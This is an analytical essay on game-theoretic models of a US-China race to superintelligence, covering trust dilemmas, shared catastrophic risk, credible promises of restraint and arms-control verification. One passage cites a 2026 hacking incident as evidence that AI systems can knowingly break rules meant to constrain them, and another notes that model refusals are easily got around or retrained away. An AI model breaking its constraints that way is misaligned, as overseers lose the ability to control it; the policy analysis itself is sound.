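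Whether anyone can restrain Xi matters more. Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that autocracies in which civilian elites could punish the leader started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Military juntas and rulers with personal control of the state started conflicts more often. China long resembled the autocracies with strong civilian elites, but Xi has weakened the limits on his power. He ended presidential term limits in 2018, and his purges have reached the top of the armed forces. The party expelled General He Weidong in October 2025 and put Zhang Youxia, the most senior remaining general, under investigation three months later.

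The purges may make war less attractive for now, since inexperienced commanders would have to fight it. But they may also leave fewer people willing to tell Xi that an attack would fail. Because Xi has no fixed date for leaving office, he has less reason than an American president to assume that someone else will face the consequences of waiting.

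## When states hold back in the race itself

Attacking a rival's AI programme is a drastic step that few governments will ever seriously consider. Whether to race is a more ordinary choice, which a government faces whenever it decides, for example, how much safety testing to require of developers. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, but whether racing is sensible also depends heavily on what each country would want to do if it knew the other was slowing down too.

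### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the game in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whether or not the other stays silent, so both talk and end up worse off than if neither had.

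In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each state would most like both to hold back, and races only if it fears the other will race. The name "stag hunt" refers to hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but who may each go after a hare instead if they doubt the others.

The table gives example payoffs to one state in each game.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
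|---|---|---|
| It races alone (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 4 |
| Both race (P) | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back alone (S) | 0 | 0 |

Let q be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and racing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. In the trust dilemma, the state does at least as well by holding back if

q ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

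With the numbers in the table, a government will hold back only if q is at least two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, even though it would rather nobody raced. In the prisoner's dilemma, it will race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They start from what advocates of racing usually assume: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. An AI system able to overpower a nuclear-armed country could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to give one state such a lead, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. The project might also provoke an attack,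 and could give a few people at home the means to seize power. A state that accepts the case for racing therefore has good reason to fear its own project as well as its rival's.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Their table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. With the payoffs given here, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states could cooperate even if they cannot check on each other perfectly.

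That low threshold depends on racing being almost as bad as losing the race. A government might instead think it could survive a race but not a rival's victory. If holding back while the rival raced were worth −20, the threshold would rise to 72 per cent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

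*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as the country's own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, safety work that slows progress always makes a country less secure, so both countries do too little of it. The paper justifies the measure by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a more distant one. But the formula leaves out disaster, so fear of disaster cannot restrain either country in the model. The result therefore depends on the assumption that leaders think this way.

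*Against racing to AGI* also sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but rejects it. One of its objections is that racing makes a rival more likely to race. In a trust dilemma, a government that mistakenly fears its rival will race can make that fear come true, because by racing it gives the rival a good reason to do the same.

### When the race goes on for many rounds

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two states may hold back if they expect to face the same choice again. Suppose each holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. Let δ be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Holding back for good is worth R/(1 − δ). Racing now brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint can last if

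δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, a state will hold back only if δ is at least 0.5. A state that weights the next round at 80 per cent of this one will hold back, because it would lose more from the long race that followed than it would gain from racing alone.

An AI race might not last long enough for this threat to work, because a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would have no later round to fear. If each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last, a δ of 0.8 falls to 0.4 and cooperation fails. Cooperation survives only if that chance is no higher than 37.5 per cent. Two governments could therefore hold back for years while superintelligence seemed distant, then start racing once it seemed near.

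Secrecy makes restraint harder still. If a state could race for two rounds before its rival noticed, δ would have to be at least 0.71. A state with a δ of 0.8 that thinks each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last has an effective δ of 0.64. It would hold back if its rival would notice at once, but not if its rival would take two rounds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of two AI companies. The longer a company can hide its best systems, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

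*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. In each round, each country chooses between a normal pace of development and a faster one that neglects safety, so restraint means keeping to the normal pace rather than stopping. Any round may produce AGI, which ends the game. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from better AI.

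If AGI is unlikely in any one round, these ordinary returns matter most, and the countries can cooperate as long as they earn more in the meantime when both are careful than when both are hasty. That condition is hard to meet because companies usually expect to earn more by releasing better products sooner, although haste might cause accidents that put customers off.

### When fear of losing control restrains both sides

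Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented an early model of the conflict between speed and safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, each developer's score is its capability minus the safety level it chooses. The highest score wins, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing. Suppose one developer has a capability of 0.7, another has 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The weaker developer can win by cutting its safety to just below 0.4, which gives the stronger one a reason to cut its own.

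Abraham and colleagues work out how much shared danger it takes to stop this. In the version of their model with only one round, racing is no longer the best choice against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Here A is the value of getting AGI first, B is the value of getting it second, and c is the harm both countries expect if either hurries. If only one country hurries, x is the careful country's chance of still coming first.

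Suppose first place is worth 100 (A), second place is worth 20 (B), and x is 0.25. Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of coming first from a half to three-quarters, which is worth 20. If c is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 20, both can hold back, although each will still race if it expects the other to. Raising the value of second place also makes it easier for both to hold back. If B were 60, c would only have to be above 10.

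Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger. If the United States put c at 30 and China put it at 10, China would race whatever the United States did. American leaders who knew this would race too, since in the model one country racing is enough to expose both to the full danger. Both sides will therefore hold back only if even the less worried government sees enough danger in racing.

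Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to a pause on superintelligence. They assume that racing brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. In a simplified case, safe victory is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0. Two evenly matched states each have an even chance of winning if both pause, while a state that races alone is certain to win unless there is a catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe, and pausing is worth 0.5, so a state would pause if the harm were at least 2.3 times the value of victory. If the loser could still expect half the prize, a harm of 0.67 times that value would be enough.

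In Roussel and colleagues' full model, the two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because neither can be sure that a sprint would succeed. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while its rival races to catch up.

This last possibility complicates one argument for racing. Rendall and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", by which he means that the United States could give up part of its lead to work on safety. It might do so, but if China were less afraid of losing control, an American pause would be China's best chance to overtake.

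### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow anyone down

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that a greater danger might not make states more careful. In Tan's model, two countries are already racing, and each chooses between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so. If the AI proves unsafe, both suffer the same harm whoever deployed it, so the harm cancels out when a country compares its two options.

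Suppose deployment costs 10, the winner takes the whole prize, and the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Failure would cost each country 100. Deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, since 80 per cent of 12.5 covers the cost of deployment. But after counting the expected harm of 20, a country gains overall only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Between those two values, each country would deploy first despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If failure would cost 400, the upper limit would rise to 112.5 and the lower limit would not change, so a worse catastrophe would make the region larger.

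Tan's result depends on the rival being ready to deploy. If the rival would wait, a country that also waited would avoid the disaster, so the full harm would count against deploying first. With a prize worth between 12.5 and 37.5, each country would do whatever it expected the other to do. That is a trust dilemma, so Tan's argument is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's. Tan describes two countries that have already lost trust in each other, whereas Katzke and Futerman stress that the countries could still do better.

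Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which shared danger fails to restrain a state. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead. Restraint would be safer only if the United States were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back.

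A country's confidence in its own safety work can make matters worse. If a country in Tan's example thinks its AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, letting the rival deploy first adds 10 to the expected harm. That equals the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even a system that was worth nothing to it to keep its rival from deploying first.

Sharing safety research would weaken this motive. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of AI. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government could also share methods for controlling AI, even if it did not trust its rival enough to slow down. Some of those methods, however, might also help the rival build better AI.

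Tan also proposes that the winner share the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent would keep either country from deploying until deployment benefited the two countries combined. Another proposal is for a country to put down a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed an AI system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the harm that each country would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could afford this if the danger were global ruin, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. No existing authority could collect such a deposit from the United States or China.

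### When the danger builds up over time

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which both economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

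Root's finding is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier. A possible explanation is that each extra round gives a rival another chance at a breakthrough it could use to win outright. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last game, where the dangers of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI accumulate, giving both countries a reason to work together against that spread.

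In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger also builds up over time. Two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that could end their profits for good. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, the leader goes only a limited distance ahead, then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. If the risk is moderate, either pattern can last.

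Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced, safety research moves at half their top speed, and getting ahead of it brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. Both companies then do better by keeping pace with safety research if that risk is more than about 10 per cent. If safety research moved at four-fifths of their top speed, a 4 per cent risk would be enough. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint worthwhile at a lower risk, though in one version of the model a race can persist even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI.

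Danger restrains the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model because they can stop, watch and start again. A company that stops can count on its rival's fear of disaster to slow the rival down. Danger doesn't restrain the countries in Tan's model, because a country that waits comes second. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the two governments would have to notice each other's progress and respond quickly. Their model fits years of gradual progress better than the last few weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

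### What the events of 2025 and 2026 show

By the autumn of 2026, several leaders of American AI companies publicly favoured slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh write that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

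We can't tell from these statements which game the companies are playing. In both games, everyone prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so a company that would secretly break an agreement also has reason to call for one. We would learn more from how a company or government acted when it believed its rival was already holding back.

The US government may have come close to this situation. China showed little public sign of racing to superintelligence, yet Washington kept pressing for speed. If American leaders had believed China was holding back, their push for speed would suggest a prisoner's dilemma. But many of them thought China was racing, and in either game it makes sense to race if the rival is racing.

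American chip policy fits none of the models well. In Root's first game, each country should do what it can to hold the other back, but the United States let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Perhaps officials did not think AGI would give China a decisive advantage, or they cared more about sales and influence. China may hold back from a race to superintelligence, even if it does not trust the United States, because its leaders care more about using AI widely. If those priorities changed, it could start racing whatever the United States did.

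The evidence that scientists and the public have become worried about AI is stronger than the evidence that heads of government have. Roussel and colleagues point to a 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, calling for a six-month pause, and to an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. They also cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. In their model, though, the governments' own fear of catastrophe makes a pause possible.

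Tan predicts that "warning shots", meaning serious but limited AI accidents, will not stop a race unless they lead governments to change what the winner gains or what an unsafe developer loses. Rendall and colleagues cite August 2026 investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems can knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. In September, President Trump still rejected slowing down because China might gain an advantage. His decision fits Tan's prediction, but the incident was far smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind, such as a financial crash or an AI-assisted release of a new disease.

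*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a more direct test of some of these ideas. In the game it uses, careless development earns more in every round but adds to a risk of losing everything. Without that risk, two careless players would earn 68 on average over the whole game, and two careful ones 59, so carelessness leaves both worse off only when the final risk is above about 13 per cent. In the experiment, falling behind drove players towards unsafe development.

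If governments behave like these players, the country that is behind will be harder to restrain. Most observers thought that country was China in 2026, yet the United States talked most about racing. If China's leaders doubted the value of superintelligence, they would not have felt that they were losing, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do if they came to want it.

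## Making a promise of restraint believable

A country that is behind in AI has less reason to race or attack if it believes the leading country would leave it alone. The leader can easily promise this, but a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same promise, because it too would want to avoid an attack before its AI was ready. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable.

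Power makes a state's promise of restraint harder to believe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China. When the scenario made China stronger, respondents found its threats more believable but its assurances less so. A record of past restraint made the assurances more believable.

The United States has a mixed record of keeping such promises. Before Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme, he repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for his removal. In 2011 American forces joined a military intervention against his government, which fell that year. Cebul and colleagues think the United States arguably broke its word. Other governments can consider this case when deciding whether to stake their survival on an American promise.

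### Four ways to back a promise

A state can make its words more believable by attaching a cost to them. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between tying hands, where the state arranges to incur a cost later if it breaks its word, and sinking costs, where it incurs the cost immediately, whatever happens next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs, which come later whatever the state does, and reducible costs, which come immediately but which the state can recover by keeping its word.

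| Signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Could a hostile state imitate it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its promise | Yes, but a large enough penalty would make it keep the promise | A public pledge |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Yes | A large gift to a global health fund |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Yes | Yearly payments to the same fund |
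| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the state recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Yes, but a large enough deposit would make it keep the promise | A deposit that a third country holds |

Fearon and Quek mainly studied threats. Preparing for war is expensive, and a state that cares little about a dispute is less likely to do it, so the expense is evidence of resolve. Patell and Guest find that this reasoning does not hold for a promise not to exploit AI, because a hostile state gains more from being believed than a peaceful one does and will therefore spend more on trying to convince others.

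### Why a deposit can work where a gift fails

Suppose an aggressive leading state would gain 100 by dominating its rival, while a peaceful one would gain nothing. The rival would lose 100 if dominated, and each side would lose 20 in a war now. The rival thinks there is an even chance that the leader is aggressive. It would lose 50 on average by waiting, which is more than it would lose in a war, so it attacks.

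Suppose the leader gives away 15 to show goodwill. A peaceful leader would do this to avoid losing 20 in a war, and an aggressive leader would have even more reason to, since it would still come out 85 ahead. The rival therefore learns nothing from the gift and attacks anyway. A larger gift would not help, because a peaceful leader would give no more than 20, while an aggressive one would give as much as 120 to avoid the war and gain its prize.

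Installment costs fail for the same reason, and, as Quek notes, a state may also later stop bearing them. If that state had a decisive strategic advantage, it would be hard to make it cover the installments it had missed.

Suppose instead that the leader deposits 110 with a third party, which will return it only if the leader keeps its promise. An aggressive leader that broke the promise would gain 100 and lose 110, so it does better to keep it. The rival can therefore believe the promise without knowing which kind of leader it faces. If the deposit were only 90, an aggressive leader would still gain 10 overall by breaking its promise, and the rival would attack. The same rule applies to tying hands, so a public pledge would also work if the leader would lose at least 100 by breaking it.

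In Patell and Guest's model, the leader also loses the deposit if its rival attacks first, which raises its loss from such a war from 20 to 130. A real agreement would presumably have to return the deposit in that case, or few governments would sign it.

In one special case, an aggressive state would reveal its intentions by refusing to promise restraint. This would happen if it feared war less than being threatened by a rival it had allowed to catch up, and if the penalty for breaking the promise were high enough. It would then rather fight now than bind itself.

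Quek's experiments offer some evidence that a deposit makes a commitment more believable. He told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over a piece of territory. The threat cost X nothing, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and the type of cost varied between four experiments. Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. When X could recover the cost by following through, the average rating rose from 3.11 for a threat with no cost to 4.04 for a cost of 2 and 4.95 for a cost of 10. With the other three types of cost, a threat with a cost of 2 was no more believable than one with no cost.

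This is only indirect evidence about promises. The wording of the questions also seems to have mattered a great deal, since the average rating of a threat that cost nothing ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 across the four experiments. The special advantage of reducible costs was that small ones worked, but a promise about superintelligence would need a very large one.

### When the prize outgrows the penalty

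Patell and Guest call their main difficulty the power shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. A deposit of $3 trillion is about a tenth of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI multiplied that output by ten, the deposit would be about a hundredth of it, and the gains from domination might also have grown.

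The power shift problem is especially serious for public pledges, which rely on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Two experiments found that people disapproved of leaders who broke a commitment to peace or to staying out of a conflict, but a later attempt to repeat one of them did not. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a 2026 paper, points out that audience costs also can't work as a signal if people in the rival country don't recognise them.

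A country that breaks its word could also lose the trust of foreign governments. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, tested whether this happens. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Some also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

Learning of the broken commitment lowered respondents' belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale. The share who thought they were likely to believe such commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, belief fell by only 0.16 points, and the 5-percentage-point fall in the share of believers was not statistically significant. The broken commitment did not significantly reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government.

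If people elsewhere react in the same way, breaking a promise would hurt the United States most with its rivals and least with its allies, whose help it needs more. Takei also found that people trusted later promises less. That would matter to an ordinary state, but one with a decisive strategic advantage might never need another country's trust again. Patell and Guest think even a dominant country would have some reason to keep its word, because it might prefer admiration to ruling by fear, but they doubt that this would be enough.

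The second difficulty is the type shift problem described earlier, in which a government's aims may change. In Patell and Guest's model, even a rival that is certain the present American government is peaceful holds back only if the chance that it later turns aggressive is no greater than the cost of war divided by the loss from domination. With the numbers above, that limit is 20 per cent. If each four-year presidential term brought a 10 per cent chance of a lasting turn to aggression, the rival would face a 19 per cent risk over two terms and 27 per cent over three. It would hold back if it expected superintelligence within two terms, but not if it expected superintelligence to take three.

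Patell and Guest present changing aims as a problem for tying hands as well. But a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government would also restrain a peaceful one that later turned aggressive. Changing aims do the most damage to signals that only reveal what a government wants now. A penalty can also fail if a future government wants domination more than anyone expected when the two sides set it.

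### Removing the option

A government could make itself unable to dominate its rivals, even if its successors wanted to. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Nobody would have to calculate the right penalty or predict the next president's character. For AI, it could mean building systems that cannot design decisive weapons, or that can but always refuse.

Developers can't yet build systems that refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the refusals. Anyone who holds a model's files can also cheaply retrain it to comply. The United States would therefore have to show both that a model refused and that nobody had since altered it. Its rivals would also need to be confident that it had no other powerful system in a secret data centre.

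Even a model that always refused to design weapons could help to produce them. It might discover a new material or a better sensor, which engineers could then put into a missile. A rule broad enough to prevent this would also block a great deal of useful science, which is much of the reason for building the system.

AI systems also help build their successors. A model that would never help overthrow a foreign government might still help train one that would. Patell and Guest consider a rule that a model may work only on successors that carry the same rule. This would require controlling AI behaviour across many generations, which nobody knows how to do. The rule would be dangerous even if it worked, because developers might be unable to correct a faulty system, and someone could use the same method to make bad principles permanent.

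Governments may not want to bind themselves firmly to a promise of restraint. In *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Reiter (2025) uses the crises of the Cold War to argue that states generally avoid tying their hands. Leaders wanted to keep a way out because they feared that a binding commitment would drag them into the wrong war. That fear applies less to a promise not to attack, which would keep a country out of a war, but a president might still want to keep every weapon available for an unforeseen emergency.

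### What Washington could do now

The simplest measure is a public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, which American diplomats could repeat and explain. Such a pledge is easy to make, so it would prove little by itself. Regular meetings would still let each side notice changes in the other's aims and help American officials learn whether China felt reassured. Diplomats could also draw attention to uses of AI that would benefit both countries, such as eradicating diseases.

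The United States could also put respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. It has already made the same commitment in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 with China. The government could still ask for a version without the rule. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a guarantee, and strict limits on who may use the altered model. These steps would make a change harder to hide, though they would not stop a determined president.

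Limits built into chips might be harder to evade. Researchers have proposed mechanisms called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which could prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous capabilities. These mechanisms may take several years to develop, and they would not stop a harmless-looking system from producing research that leads to weapons.

Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities without its approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. But presidents have interpreted the law narrowly. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities". A 2014 reform bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack that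 AI systems carried out in an afternoon.

Secret operations are a bigger gap, because a president can sometimes limit notice of them to eight members of Congress. Some classified weapons programmes also have a special status that lets the defence secretary share details with only a few legislators. Patell and Guest suggest tightening the rules on secret operations and ending that status for weapons derived from AI. They warn that this could backfire, because a sudden interest in rules for AI superweapons might persuade China that the United States was about to have one.

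Several weak measures together could make a promise of restraint believable, as long as they would not all fail at once. A president with a loyal Congress might be able to change the law, the model specification and the people in charge within a few months. Measures that rely on someone outside the government's control would add more credibility.

### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

In an escrow, an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner meets agreed conditions. The idea dates back at least to the Peloponnesian Wars, when Greek cities sometimes exchanged hostages, each knowing that its own would be killed if it broke the agreement.

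Patell and Guest think AI chips might make a good modern deposit. The United States could keep many of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit could last indefinitely because the United States could keep using the chips, whereas a government that expected its money back on a fixed date could wait until then to attack.

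The arrangement has serious weaknesses. A dominant United States might take the chips back by force, although it would have to do so just as it attacked its rival, before the host could destroy them. By then the chips might also have helped to design a decisive weapon, and losing them would be a small punishment. The host would also have to protect the chips from everyone else, which the Gulf states could not do for Amazon's data centres in 2026.

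To keep a deposit from losing its value as the economy grows, Patell and Guest suggest increasing it over time or using something AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But even losing the original Declaration of Independence seems unlikely to stop a government determined to rule the world.

They also discuss weapons with built-in limits, called active shields. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an enemy attack. Its owner would have a reason to fake an attack to trigger it, and the enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. It would be easier to build a missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace, because it would only have to detect its own location. But that missile could not retaliate against the rival either, so a country that converted its whole arsenal would lose its nuclear deterrent.

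Another possibility is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to military data centres if the United States strikes first. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so the penalty still depended on governments being willing to enforce it.

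Patell and Guest don't recommend adopting any of these speculative measures now. They think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they find it far from obvious that the country should.

### Promises from both sides

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would make this an official doctrine and show restraint in how it used new AI capabilities. The two governments could also work together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

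A promise of restraint is easier to believe than a promise about how the winner would behave after a decisive victory, because each side could still punish the other for breaking it. An open missile strike would also be an obvious breach, though secret sabotage would not. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to be enough, so the plan relies more on good intelligence, continued investment in AI, and above all on making society and the AI industry more resilient.

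Mazarr's optimism depends on AI advancing gradually and unevenly, so that neither country suddenly gains total superiority. He cites reports that Chinese experts don't expect a profound strategic disadvantage. If they came to expect one, a pledge not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered most. Patell and Guest's proposal tries to reduce that fear by making defeat in the race less terrible.

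Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use "restraint" differently in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026), to mean an American foreign policy with fewer military commitments and more attention to the economy. On this view, a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it was large enough to threaten American security at home, and nuclear deterrence makes that unlikely. The United States could therefore rely less on punitive trade measures and more on economic partnerships.

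A policy like this might reassure China by reducing the American military presence abroad. But Lonergan and Jensen also want light regulation and heavy investment to build up American AI, and they expect drones to replace many soldiers. A country could follow their advice and still race at full speed. Having fewer American troops in Asia would do little to reassure Chinese leaders who feared American superintelligence.

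### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Some critics do not want the United States to limit itself at all. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that AI could significantly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing heavily in it. Giving up part of that power to reassure rivals could seem foolish for a country that might soon have it.

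Patell and Guest reply that a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won, so avoiding it may matter more than keeping the ability to destroy China's independence.

The strength of this argument depends on what a government wants. In the earlier example, a peaceful leader gives up nothing it values by making a binding promise, so it should make one if there is any chance of an attack. An aggressive leader would give up a prize of 100 to avoid losing 20 in a war, so it would bind itself only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 83 per cent. The argument will therefore seldom convince someone who wants the United States to dominate China, but it should seem fairly strong to anyone else.

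A more practical worry is that a rival might keep asking for more. Once the United States showed it could bind itself, China might demand promises about Taiwan or trade in return for not attacking. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and suggest that researchers concentrate on methods suited to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. They also leave open how other countries could make similar promises, although an American government could more easily defend its own promise at home if China reciprocated.

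### How much reassurance is enough

The United States could prevent an attack without removing every doubt about its promise. With the figures used above, a rival attacks only if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance that the United States will dominate it. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible. If it is possible, they see a 60 per cent chance that the United States will gain it, and if the United States does, an 80 per cent chance that it will use the advantage against them. The overall danger is 24 per cent, so they attack. If reassurance lowers the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the danger falls to 18 per cent and they hold back, even though they still think the United States would probably use the advantage against them if it had one.

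The model also assumes that an attack would certainly stop the leader. If an attack had only an even chance of success, waiting would be better until the danger reached 40 per cent, and China would hold back in this example without any reassurance.

A promise also would not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up, or to find some other source of strength, needs protection only until then. A deposit that restrained the United States for five years might be enough if China expected to close the gap in four.

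Reassuring China becomes harder as AI improves. If Chinese leaders became 90 per cent sure that a decisive advantage was possible, and 90 per cent sure that the United States would gain it, they would hold back only if they put the chance of the United States breaking its promise below about 25 per cent. Modest measures might be enough while Chinese leaders still have doubts, but some stronger ones, such as limits built into chips, would take years to prepare. These could arrive too late if the United States began work on them only once China was frightened.

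## Checking that the other side complies

A penalty for breaking a promise deters no one if nobody can detect the breach. In the earlier trust dilemma, a government held back only if it thought its rival was at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose it puts that chance at 50 per cent, and inspectors who would catch a cheat six times in ten find nothing. It should then raise its estimate to 71 per cent, which is high enough for it to hold back.

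Governments call this kind of checking "verification." It requires its own bargain, because each side has to decide how much to let the other see.

### Showing enough without showing too much

States seldom agree to limit weapons, although an agreement would save both sides money. This is usually explained by each side's fear that the other will cheat in secret. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn where a country is weak.

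In one model, a state might arm in secret while another watches it. The watched state complies if it doesn't expect to gain by cheating. In a simplified example, it gains 50 more from successful cheating than from keeping the deal, loses 50 if caught, and loses 1 for each month of trying. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given month, inspectors need only about a 9 per cent chance of catching it that month. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, they need a 40 per cent chance of catching it.

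The inspecting state has to comply too. If inspections reveal too much, it may do better by using what it has learned to attack or to arm more effectively.

A state's openness to inspection can be placed on a scale from 0, where it shows nothing, to 100, where inspectors can go anywhere at any time. If deterring cheating requires at least 40 and the state can safely allow up to 60, any level between them will work. If deterrence requires at least 60 but the state can safely allow only 40, no level works. Below 40 the state is safe but proves too little, above 60 it proves enough but is in danger, and between the two it has both problems.

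Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in several negotiations.

| What governments wanted to limit | Was spying enough? | Did inspections seem safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | Not needed | Treaties |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | No | No | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1991–2003 | No | No | War |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | No | No agreement |
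| Medium-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Yes | Treaty |

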